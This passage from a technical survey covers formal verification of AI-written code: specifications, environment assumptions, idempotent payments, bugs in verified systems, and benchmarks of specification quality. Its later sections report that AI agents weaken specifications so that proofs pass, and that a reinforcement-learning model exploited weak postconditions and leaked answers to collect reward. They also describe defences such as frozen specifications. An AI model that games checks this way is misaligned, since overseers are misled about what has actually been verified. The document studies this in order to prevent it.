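Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had Claude Opus 4.7 build an interpreter in this way for RISC-V, an open instruction set (the definition of what each machine instruction does, which software and processor must agree on). One AI agent used descriptions of 47 instructions to write a plan that separated the core from the shell and listed the properties to prove. Other agents wrote the core in Rocq and proved those properties, and a tool translated the core into C++. The process took less than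 30 minutes, and no human intervened. The core has 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs, and the shell has 88 lines of C++.

The JALR instruction is an example of what the agents had to specify. It adds an offset to the value in one register, clears the last bit of the result to make it even, and jumps to that address. It also saves a return address, which is the current address plus 4, in another register. If the current address is 1,000, the first register contains 2,003 and the offset is 4, the program jumps to 2,006 and saves 1,004. The specification requires these effects, and a frame condition requires memory, all other registers, the trace of outside events and several other parts of the machine's state to stay the same. Even a pure function needs a frame condition, because the new state it returns could contain unintended changes.

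Pure functions make aliasing less dangerous. The JALR instruction may use the same register for the jump address and the return address. Suppose that register contains 2,000, the offset is 0, and the return address is 1,004. Code that saves the return address first would overwrite 2,000 with 1,004 and then jump to 1,004. The Rocq function reads from the old state, which never changes, so it correctly jumps to 2,000.

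The proofs do not cover the shell, which could load a program at the wrong address, reverse the order of its bytes, or ignore the new state that the core returns. Fang and Xiong also assume that the translation into C++ is faithful. The finished interpreter passed all 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing or hanging. The tests would probably have exposed a gross error in the shell, but a language model wrote them, so the tests and the code may contain the same misreading.

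An interpreter suits this design because it does little besides compute. In a bank's payment system, the core could take the balances and a request, and return the new balances with a list of actions, such as writing to the disk or sending Bob a message. A proof could show that the list is always right, but the shell might still carry out the actions in the wrong order, perform one twice, or crash halfway through. All the problems of the last three sections would then be in the unproved shell, however short it is. FSCQ avoids some of these problems by including a model of the disk in its proofs, which lets them cover the order of the writes. It still relies on an unproved Haskell driver to connect it to the operating system.

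### Scripts that consist of side effects

Some programs consist almost entirely of side effects. Scripts in Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely, install software, copy files and create user accounts. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a verifier for such scripts.

The specification is a formal query that reads almost like English, such as `create file at "/etc/file.txt"`, so that users who can't program can check it. A hand-made knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the name of the package for the Python library numpy on Debian, a version of Linux (`python3-numpy`). Astrogator represents a computer as a collection of things that may or may not exist, like files and users, with properties such as a file's owner. It works out what the script and the query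 would each change from every relevant starting state, and accepts the script if the script makes all the changes in the query.

Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to write ten scripts for each of 21 tasks. They ran the scripts on virtual machines to find out which were correct, and compared the results with Astrogator's verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct scripts | 277 (83%) | 57 |
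| 926 incorrect scripts | 70 | 856 (92%) |

About one in five of the accepted scripts was therefore wrong. That share depends heavily on how many scripts are correct before checking, and only 27 per cent of these were, since most of the models were small. If 90 per cent had been correct and Astrogator's two success rates had stayed the same, about 99 per cent of the accepted scripts would have been correct. But better models might make mistakes that are harder to catch.

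Most of the wrongly accepted scripts would have worked under some further assumption. For one task, 49 scripts copied a file from the wrong computer, which would be harmless if both computers had the same file. Astrogator can report such assumptions to the user, but the experiment did not use this feature.

Seven other scripts did something the user would not have wanted. Some overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing, and the rest always restarted the computer instead of only when necessary. Astrogator accepted them because it deliberately allows extra actions. A strict frame condition would reject a script that installs the program git before using it to download code, although most users would welcome the extra step. Councilman and colleagues suggest that a query of the form "if the file does not exist, create it" should also mean "otherwise leave it alone".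 This would catch all seven scripts and still allow a script to install git.

Astrogator does not support scripts that run shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. A shell command can change almost anything on a computer, so the verifier would need a specification for each command a script might use. Coding agents do much of their work through such commands.

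## Specifying dependencies on outside systems

Almost every program relies on code outside its proof, such as libraries, the operating system, a database or another company's servers. For each of these, someone writes a contract, a statement about the outside system that the proof assumes without proving. Such a contract is an environment assumption, and it plays the same role as domain knowledge in Zave and Jackson's scheme.

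### Declaring an assumed contract

Suppose Bob's account is at another bank, so `transfer` has to call an outside payment service. In Verus, the function that contacts the service might look like this:

```
#[verifier::external_body]
fn pay(key: u64, to: u64, amount: u64) -> (r: Reply)
    requires amount > 0,
    ensures  r == Reply::Paid,
{
    // ordinary Rust code that contacts the service
}
```

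The label `external_body` makes Verus use the contract without checking the code in braces. The contract here is false because it promises that every payment succeeds. Verus would still accept it, and would then accept a version of `transfer` that has no code for a refused payment. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains that a similar declaration can attach a contract to an existing library function.

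A contract that contradicts itself does more damage, because it makes anything provable, just as `assume(false)` does. Suppose a proof can use both a statement $P$ and its opposite. Then "$P$ or 2 = 5" is true because $P$ is true. But $P$ is also false, so the other half, 2 = 5, has to be true. In Lean, the keyword `axiom` declares an assumption, and Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's manual, shows that a single false axiom is enough to prove that 2 = 5:

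```
axiom wrong : False
theorem two_is_five : 2 = 5 := wrong.elim
```

Nobody would write that axiom by accident, but a small omission can have the same effect. Dafny's *Modeling External State Correctly* describes a table of keys and values that is written in C#, outside the proof. Its contract for storing a value amounts to this:

```
method {:extern} Store(k: string, v: string)
  ensures this.table == old(this.table)[k := v]
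```

Suppose a programmer declares an `extern` method that stores a value in a table but forgets the line `modifies this`. If the method had a body in Dafny, the verifier would report an error at the line that changes the table. An `extern` method has no body to check, so Dafny assumes that the table stays the same. After a program stores a value in an empty table, Dafny therefore concludes that the table contains the value and is also empty. Because of this contradiction, Dafny accepts `assert false`, along with any other claim about the code that follows.

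The recommended way to catch such mistakes in Dafny is to write a dummy version of the outside code in Dafny itself. If the dummy satisfies the contract, the contract cannot be contradictory, although it may still be wrong about the real code. In the example, the contract requires a new value to replace the old one under the same key, but the accompanying C# table stores values with `Add`, which raises an error if the key is already present. A verified program that stored two values under one key would therefore crash.

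AI systems have so far been of limited help in choosing these contracts. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used two AI provers on cryptographic code. The provers handled routine steps well, but people had to choose the axioms for outside interfaces because that is a design decision rather than a proof search. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI system writing a model of existing code may leave out an error path or assume that a callback never re-enters the program.

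A callback is a call that outside code makes into the program, sometimes before the program's own call has returned. Suppose `transfer` contacts the payment service before it lowers Alice's balance of 100. If the service calls `transfer` again before the balance is lowered, the balance check passes a second time and Alice can pay out 200. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, cites the attack on the DAO, a fund on the Ethereum blockchain, as an example. The attacker's code repeatedly re-entered one of the fund's functions and collected money several times in one transaction.

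### When the payment service does not answer

Suppose `transfer` asks the service to pay Bob 30, waits ten seconds and receives no reply. There are several possible reasons:

| What happened | Effect of sending the request again |
|---|---|
| The request never arrived | Bob receives 30, as intended |
| The service paid Bob, but its reply got lost | Bob receives 60 |
| The service is still processing the request | Bob may receive 60 |

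The program cannot distinguish between these cases. According to *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, even reconnecting does not reveal whether the original request succeeded.

The usual remedy is a request identifier, which payment companies call an idempotency key. The program picks a random key for each payment and sends it with every attempt. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

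Sending the key has no effect if the service ignores it, and services that honour keys do so for different lengths of time. Stripe tells callers to retry with the same key and the same details for up to 24 hours, and then to stop and find out what happened by other means. After that time, Stripe may have deleted the key and will then treat a retry as a new request. The billing company Chargebee gives a limit of 30 minutes in its *Idempotent requests*. A program that retries after two hours would be safe with Stripe but could charge a customer twice through Chargebee. There is also no finished standard for sending keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

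The bank therefore has to write down what it assumes about its own service. Let $n_k$ be the total number of times that the service ever pays out for the key $k$, and let $W$ be the time for which it honours keys. The assumption is

$$\text{same}(k) \;\land\; \text{last}(k) - \text{first}(k) < W \;\Rightarrow\; n_k \le 1$$

$$\text{reply}(k) = \text{paid} \;\Rightarrow\; n_k \ge 1$$

$$\text{reply}(k) = \text{refused} \;\Rightarrow\; n_k = 0$$

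Here $\text{same}(k)$ means that all requests with the key $k$ have the same payee and amount, and $\text{first}(k)$ and $\text{last}(k)$ are the times when the earliest and latest of them reach the service. No line covers a timeout, because the caller can't conclude anything from the lack of a reply.

A proof can now show that the service pays Bob at most once, provided that the program chooses a new key for each payment, saves the key to disk before the first attempt so that it can reuse the key after a crash, never changes the payment details between attempts, and stops retrying in time. The last condition requires a further assumption about clocks and the network. If a request takes at most $d$ to arrive, the program must send its final retry less than $W - d$ after its first attempt. Real networks have no fixed maximum delay and clocks can be wrong, so a careful programmer leaves a wide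 margin.

The proof cannot show that Bob receives the money, so `transfer` needs a third possible result, "unknown", besides "paid" and "refused". The bank also needs somewhere to keep money whose fate is unknown. If Alice starts with 100, it can maintain the invariant

$$\text{balance} + \text{held} + \text{sent} = 100$$

When the payment begins, 30 moves from her balance to the held amount. It moves to "sent" if the service replies that it has paid, and back to her balance if the service refuses. After a timeout, it stays in the held amount until the program or a member of staff finds out whether the service paid.

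Even the line about refusals is easy to get wrong. If a retry reaches Stripe while the original request is still running, the retry gets a conflict error, and Stripe does not save a result for it. A program that treated every error as a refusal would give Alice her 30 back while the payment to Bob was still going through. The code that sorts the service's real replies into "paid", "refused" and "unknown" therefore needs as much care as the formulas.

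### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

To find out how often such assumptions fail, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reading and testing the code of three research systems. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data on several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

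| System | Verified with | Layer that talks to the outside | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Dafny | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | Coq | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Coq | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 11 | 2 | 3 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols that the servers use to agree with one another, although these are notoriously hard to program and the team looked for such mistakes specifically. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled were in the protocols. In a mailing-list message titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would be with systems that people had checked by other methods at the same cost. The objection is reasonable, and Fonseca and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two bug counts,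 since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.

The shim layer passes messages and files between the verified code and the operating system. Of its 11 bugs, five involved communication, three involved files, and three involved limits on memory or message size. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder messages, but the algorithm they ran assumed a reliable network. When the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. When a message got lost, the server could refuse later updates that depended on it. The developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the communication properties in their model hold, but UDP does not have those properties.

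Verdi crashed when a single read from a network connection returned only part of a request, because its code treated every read as a complete request. It also deleted its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. A restarting server treated any failure to open the snapshot as a sign that no snapshot existed, so a temporary shortage of memory could make it respond as if nobody had ever stored any data.

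One of the 11 bugs appeared in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each missing log entry, so it ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

The specification bug in IronFleet is that the specification does not require repeated requests to be executed only once, which would matter to anyone who wanted to avoid double payments. The code does recognise repeats and execute each request once, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not cover repeated requests, and they added a comment to say so. In Chapar, an assertion in an example program could never fail because it repeated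 a condition that the program had just checked.

The tool bugs were all in IronFleet's verification software. Its build tool reported success whenever the solver crashed, even for a program that asserted `false`. The solver did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. The verifier also reported that it had found no errors when a user interrupted it.

Three research prototypes, though a small sample, show that a few hundred lines of code between a verified program and the outside world can contain most of the bugs.

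### Weakening, testing and monitoring assumptions

One remedy is to assume less. If Chapar's developers had modelled a network that can lose and repeat messages, their proof would have failed until they added code to handle both. This takes more work, and some assumptions are unavoidable. If the bank assumed nothing about its payment service, it could prove nothing about what Bob receives, because the service could keep the money.

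Developers can test the remaining assumptions against the real dependency. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that intercepts a program's calls to the operating system. It repeats and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and returns unexpected errors, all of which the operating system is allowed to do. PK also tests the specifications and the verification tools. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though the team designed it after finding them. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* (Fedchin, Dean and colleagues) describes tools that generate tests for Dafny programs. These tests check postconditions while the compiled program runs. One aim is to increase confidence in the contracts of outside libraries.

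To test the payment service, the bank could send the same key twice, resend it with a different amount, and resend it while the first request is still running. It could also resend the key after 25 hours, to check that its program is right to stop resending before then. The bank would probably run these tests on a trial version of the service, which may behave differently from the live one.

Monitoring checks an assumption while the software is in use. For example, the bank can compare its own list of keys with the service's statement every night. This would reveal a double payment only hours after it happened, but in time to ask for the money back. The bank cannot detect one from the service's replies, because both attempts may receive the same answer, "paid".

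Verified code may also have unverified callers, and an ordinary precondition does not stop them from calling `transfer` with an amount of −30. In *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, Cok and Leino propose a kind of precondition, `recommends`, that the function must check itself. The verifier then proves that if the condition is false, the function raises an error and changes nothing.

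Finally, people can prove that a dependency meets its contract instead of just assuming it. *Connecting Higher-Order Separation Logic to a First-Order Outside World* begins with assumed contracts for the C functions that read and print a character, then connects those contracts to the operating system that carries out the functions. Similarly, Category Labs wrote a contract for its database, used it in proofs about other code, and plans to prove that the database meets it. A bank can't do this with a payment company whose code it has never seen. Even a verified operating system depends on assumptions about the processor.

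### Vague documentation and later updates

People usually write these contracts from documentation, which may omit the behaviour that matters. Chapar sent its messages through a function in OCaml's standard library. If a message was too large for UDP, the function reported an error but kept the beginning of the message in a buffer, and could later send it joined to another message. The receiving server might then store data that no client had sent. The documentation did not mention that the function kept part of the message, so anyone relying on it, human or AI, would probably have assumed that a failed message leaves nothing behind. OCaml's developers confirmed the problem when Fonseca and colleagues reported it.

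Even a sentence from clear documentation can mislead out of context. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* says that after a failed connection a caller can retry with the same key and "the customer is charged only once". A contract based on that sentence alone would leave out the 24-hour limit.

A true contract can also become false when the dependency changes. Some Verus contracts cover every implementation of an interface, and Verus warns that the proof then relies on all of them, including ones nobody has written yet.

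Category Labs had a bug of this kind inside its own software. Monad runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then checks that those balances are still valid. To avoid rerunning transactions needlessly, programmers relaxed this check so that a payment of 1 requires a balance of at least 1 rather than an exact match with the provisional balance. Code that depended on the exact balance then had to request the stricter check. The change was poorly documented, so colleagues who were writing such code at the same time did not know this, and a server on a test network crashed. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the bug in the code, but found it when given a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample.

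A team can protect itself from changes in a library by pinning its version and rerunning its contract tests before every upgrade. An online service may change without the team installing anything, so its contract tests have to run regularly.

### Does a proof under assumptions prove anything useful?

A sceptic could say that such a proof reveals little about the system people actually use. Verdi's proof was valid, but its servers could still crash or lose data. An online shop is an even harder case because most of its code passes data between customers, a database and a payment service, so the assumed contracts may be longer than the part anyone can prove.

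Defenders reply that a proof's assumptions list what remains to be tested. Ordinary software comes with no such list, so a tester has to suspect all of it. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (2012) describes a method that uses automatically generated tests to check what a verifier has not soundly proved. Current tools can produce much of the list of assumptions. In Lean, `#print axioms` displays every axiom that a theorem depends on. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* names the few keywords that introduce an assumption, so a reviewer can search for them. Category Labs' proof that accepted transactions can always pay their fees depends on seven stated properties of the engine that executes them.

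This is a good reply when the verified part is difficult and the boundary is small, as in the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied. But the list is never complete. Verdi's proof had no axiom stating that the stack was large enough, and IronFleet's specification did not cover the possibility that its build tool might ignore a crash. Lean's `extern` label can also create an unlisted assumption, as Jiang, Böving and Srinivas (2024) discuss in an online forum. The label makes the compiler replace a function with one written in C. If the function also has a definition in Lean, proofs use that definition while the running program uses the C code, and `#print axioms` does not report the assumption that the two agree.

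## Checking whether the specification is right

IronFleet's proof was valid even though its specification let a server execute the same request twice. To find such a gap, people can test the specification on results they already know to be right or wrong and see which ones it accepts, since checking the proof again cannot reveal it.

### Five ways to get it wrong

Each of these mistakes could occur in a specification of `transfer`:

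| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The precondition requires `amount > 0` and also `amount < 0` | No input is permitted, so every program meets the specification |
| Too strong | The postcondition requires `balance[from] > 0` | A correct program fails when Alice pays out her whole balance |
| Too weak | There is no frame condition | A program that also empties Carol's account passes |
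| Vacuous | The only postcondition is that the two balances keep the same sum | A program that does nothing passes |
| Never attached | The full contract is in a separate file that the function doesn't refer to | The verifier never compares the function with the contract |

The rule about the sum sounds like a real safeguard:

```
ensures balance[from] + balance[to]
     == old(balance[from]) + old(balance[to])
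```

A `transfer` function that does nothing passes a property-based test of this rule, and a verifier would prove that it obeys the rule for all balances and amounts. The verifier would also accept a function that takes 30 from Bob and gives it to Alice. The rule is vacuous on its own but useful alongside others.

People usually notice a postcondition that is too strong, because correct code fails verification. A postcondition that is too weak is easy to miss, because it doesn't make anything fail. A contradictory precondition is also easy to miss, because the verifier accepts the function whatever its body contains. The problem appears only when other verified code calls the function and the verifier rejects every call.

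### Soundness and completeness on a set of tests

A sound specification rejects no correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects every incorrect behaviour. Nobody can check either property on all inputs without already having a perfect specification to compare with. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, therefore measures them on a finite set of tests. Let $T$ be a set of inputs $i$ with correct outputs $o$, and let $\varphi(i, o)$ mean that the specification accepts $o$ as the result for $i$. The specification is sound on $T$ if

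$$\varphi(i, o) \text{ is true for every } (i, o) \in T$$

To measure completeness, a tool changes each correct output into several wrong ones, which are called mutants. The score is the share of mutants that the specification rejects:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{number of wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{number of wrong outputs tried}}$$

Lahiri's main example is a method that should return the elements two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for it that amounts to this, where `common` is the result and `v in a[..]` means that `v` occurs in the array `a`:

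```
ensures forall v :: v in common ==> (v in a[..] && v in b[..])
ensures forall m, n :: 0 <= m < n < |common| ==>
          common[m] != common[n]
```

The first postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, and the second forbids repeats. Experts who reviewed the specification rated it strong. One of the tests has the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], whose common elements are 4 and 5. The last column of this table replaces the first `==>` with `<==>`, which means "exactly when":

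| Output | Correct? | Original specification | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,5,9] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,5,5] | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The original specification is sound on this test, but it rejects only three of the five wrong outputs. That gives it a completeness of 0.6, the same score it got from Lahiri's tool. The specification never requires the common elements to be in the result, so it accepts an empty list for every pair of arrays. The version with `<==>` rejects all five wrong outputs.

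A specification with quantifiers such as `forall` cannot always be run like a program, so Lahiri uses Dafny to check it. Lahiri's tool replaces the method body with a line that returns one fixed output for one fixed input, then runs Dafny's verifier on the result. Verification can fail because the solver could not find a proof, even when the specification allows the output. The tool therefore tries wrong outputs only after Dafny has accepted the correct ones. Only a value changes between the two attempts, so Lahiri argues that a failure on a wrong output is strong evidence that the specification rejects it.

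The tool worked on 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the experts' ratings. It found at least two more specifications that the experts had rated "strong" but that were too weak. One was supposed to require the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it accepted any number at least that large. The soundness check also found mistakes in the tests, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

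Both measures can be applied before any program exists, but they are only as good as the tests and the mutants. For example, Lahiri's postcondition for "remove duplicates" wrongly accepts [1,1,3,4] for the list [1,2,3,2,4], where the correct answer is [1,3,4]. It rejects mutants that drop a number from the correct answer or add one that doesn't belong. Only a mutant that repeats a number already in the answer reveals the gap. Lahiri writes that mutants should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make, and that this is hard to achieve.

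### Changing the program

When a verified program already exists, a tool can mutate the code instead. It makes a small change, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the altered program behaves differently and still passes, the specification doesn't cover that behaviour. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a program for the same common-elements problem. Deleting one `if` block makes the program return an empty list every time, and Dafny still accepts it.

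The choice of changes matters here too. Suppose `transfer` has only the rule about the sum. Deleting either of its two lines changes the sum, and so does swapping the plus or the minus sign, so the verifier rejects all four mutants and the specification looks strong. But deleting both lines leaves the sum unchanged, so the verifier would accept that mutant. Amaral and colleagues include deleting a whole method body among the changes that suit Dafny, which would expose the problem.

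They ran their tool on 794 Dafny programs from real projects, examined 284 of the mutants that still verified, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 57 mutants examined. Many surviving mutants are harmless because the change doesn't affect what the program does. A rejected mutant is not firm evidence of a strong specification, since Dafny may reject it only because the change broke a loop invariant or the proof that a loop ends.

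Amaral and colleagues also describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, which mutates the specification by making a postcondition stricter, then checks whether the program still verifies. If the program passes, it does more than the original specification requires, and a person can decide whether they meant the stricter version. IronSpec found two faults in 14 Dafny methods this way.

### Running the postcondition as a program

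A faster method is to turn the postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and checks whether the output satisfies the postcondition. For example, a condition on every position in a list becomes a loop over the list. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built Post2Exe, which does this for Verus. They used it to check their benchmark of 1,006 programming-competition problems, each with a specification, a Rust program and a proof.

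The wrong outputs came from three sources: plausible but flawed programs requested from a language model, small automatic changes to the correct program, and direct changes to correct outputs. A typical problem had about 2,600 wrong outputs. Post2Exe could convert 85 per cent of the postconditions. The rest included conditions on infinitely many values, such as "for every integer", which no loop can finish checking, so people reviewed those by hand.

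The process uncovered 60 incomplete postconditions, although human experts had already reviewed the specifications. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted [−9,−8].

Tests of the postcondition cannot reveal a bad precondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, demonstrated this with a deliberately faulty specification. Its postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one, but its precondition excluded all the inputs that the program was supposed to handle. They therefore recommend a third measure, the share of required inputs that the precondition permits, which was zero for that specification. Their experiments don't show how often language models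 make this mistake.

### How well models write specifications

Xie and colleagues also gave ten models one attempt at each problem. GPT-5.5, the best of them, wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95.4 per cent and a correct specification for 27.2 per cent. To count as correct, a precondition had to be equivalent to the experts' version, and a postcondition had to give the correct result on every test.

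These models date from the spring of 2026, and their successors probably do better. Such scores can change quickly, as they did for proofs. Given both the code and the specification, GPT-5.5 produced an accepted proof for only 13.8 per cent of the problems. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for an earlier version of the benchmark, after they had translated the problems into Lean. The proofs took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. This result supports the view in *Pre-QED* that deciding what to prove has replaced writing the proof as the bottleneck.

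Weaker models write some checks that are too loose to catch faults and others so strict that correct programs fail them. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked models to insert checks at points inside correct programs. In a program that merges overlapping time intervals, a model might write `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of any list. It might also require that the intervals not overlap before the program has merged them, which fails on ordinary inputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.63 for checks that held on correct programs and 0.26 for checks that caught faulty ones.

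*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a better procedure, VeriSpecGen, which splits a request into single requirements and writes tests for each. For example, a request might ask for the most frequent number in a list and give a rule for ties. A specification without that rule would accept either number for [1, 2]. When a test exposes this, VeriSpecGen traces the failure to the requirement about ties and has a language model repair only that clause. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reached 86.6 per cent on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks. Across several models, it beat the benchmark's standard method by up to 31.8 percentage points. However, the tests' expected outputs come from a reference program, which a language model may have written. Any misreading of the request in that program would carry over into the tests.

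### Errors in the answer key

Some low scores result from flaws in the benchmark. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, accepts a model's specification only if someone can prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents work through the whole set and explain each failure. This analysis found arguably wrong references in 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 13 other problems, the description had more than one reasonable reading, so a model could fail by choosing a different reading from the one used in the reference.

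The effect on the scores was large. Over several runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 159 problems but could prove equivalence to the reference for only 67. The figure of 159 is less certain because it depends on the agents' own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. They also point out that a proof of equivalence doesn't guarantee a good specification, since any two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent, even if they were meant to require different things.

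Nair and colleagues give an example of a faulty CLEVER reference. For a triangle with base $a$ and height $h$, it requires

$$a = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\text{result} = 0 \;\land\; (a \ne 0 \Rightarrow 2 \cdot \text{result} / a = h)\big)$$

The outer brackets are misplaced, so the whole condition applies only when the base is 0. With a base of 2 and a height of 3, the area is 3, but the reference accepts 999. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the correct formula, which no one could have proved equivalent to this reference.

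The software that runs the checks can also fail. In Nair and colleagues' experiment, 469 specifications did not pass the tests, and in 357 of those cases the testing software had reported an error of its own. To interpret a score for specification quality, readers therefore need to know how many of the failures are confirmed counterexamples.

### Verified code with nothing specified

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how little a high verification rate can mean. They had Claude Opus 4.7 reproduce a published method that writes Python programs by way of Dafny, and applied it to the HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 samples, or 99.1 per cent. The accepted samples divided as follows:

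| Accepted samples | Share |
|---|---|
| No postcondition at all | 94.7% |
| A postcondition, but no reference to a separately defined specification | 3.4% |
| A postcondition that refers to a separately defined specification | 1.9% |

For the samples without a postcondition, Dafny had still proved, for example, that the program finishes and never reads past the end of an array, but not that it gives the right answer. The example in the published prompt had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame using the acceptance rate to measure quality, rather than the method itself, which checks expected results by running the program.

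They stress that their test for the 1.9 per cent is purely syntactic. It checks whether a postcondition contains the name of a predicate or function from the specification file. The postcondition `result == 2 * x` completely specifies the result of a function that doubles a number, but it fails the test because it contains no such name. A postcondition that refers to a predicate defined as `true` would pass. The 1.9 per cent is therefore not the share of meaningful specifications. The 94.7 per cent is easier to interpret, because a function without a postcondition has no specification of its result.

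Their own system, VCG, requires every component to pass this test. They used it to write Rust programs for two benchmarks and ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests. Of these, 124 of 1,080 (11.5 per cent) failed on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) on the other. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests themselves, would have the same effect.

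The second benchmark was part of VeriContest, so they could also apply its checks to the specifications. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, only 535 also passed these checks. The other 781 seemed to work, but their specifications did not match the experts' closely enough. A later change could therefore break one of these programs without causing its proof to fail.

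### Weakening a specification until the proof passes

In most of these experiments, a model cannot change a specification after writing it. When an agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can respond to a failed proof by repairing the code, looking for a better proof, or changing the specification, and changing the specification is often the least work.

Suppose an agent writes `transfer` with fixed-width integers, and Verus rejects it because Bob's balance could overflow. A good repair would refuse payments that are too large, but then the function needs a way to report a refusal, and the code that calls it has to handle one. The agent can instead add a precondition:

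```
requires balance[to] + amount <= 1000
```

Verus now accepts the function, but the proof covers only customers who end up with £10 or less. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An agent whose task is to make the verifier report success can do so with either repair, and the second is quicker.

A detailed specification also makes success less likely, because there is more to prove. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, had models write code against their own specifications for 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The specifications were a major bottleneck, and more sophisticated ones did not reliably lead to more verified programs. Qian and colleagues therefore count a task as solved only if the code passes verification and the specification covers every requirement on a human-written list. In their scoring, a precondition earns no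 credit if it excludes inputs that the reference permits, so the £10 limit would fail.

Training can teach a model to exploit gaps in a specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned a reward whenever Dafny accepted its program. In one task, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number earned the full reward. In other tasks, the prompt accidentally included a helper function with the answer, and the model's program returned that function's result. The specifications were already weak in these cases, so the experiment doesn't show a model creating gaps.

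There are few figures on how often agents weaken a specification themselves. The closest comes from the VeriFast study by Fan and colleagues, in which models altered about 8 per cent of preconditions and postconditions, though some of those changes may have been misunderstandings.

### Fixing the statement before the proof

The simplest protection is to settle the specification first and not let the proving agent edit it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a workflow for turning equations into Lean theorems. Before any proof begins, every statement must pass checks of its meaning and numerical values, and a check that it isn't vacuous. A person looks at any failure that an agent can't easily fix.

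In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a person checks that the specification matches what was intended, while AI agents search for bad behaviour that it would accept. Each counterexample they find becomes a permanent test, which the specification must reject. The specification is then frozen after this review. A proof can still fail because the specification is wrong, so an agent that finds it unworkable can report a conflict with evidence, but cannot change the text.

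A rule like this needs enforcement, because an agent may change a statement by accident or without reporting it. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem and the generated code around it to match the original byte for byte after the agent finished. In Verus, proof annotations are mixed in with the program, so an exact comparison would reject every solution. *TLA-Verus* (2026) therefore uses a tool that removes the annotations from both versions and requires the contracts, specification functions and executable code to be the same. A separate check rejects any new `assume` or similar shortcut.

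It is not enough to compare only the theorem. Suppose the contract of `transfer` has one postcondition:

```
ensures transfer_is_correct(from, to, amount)
```

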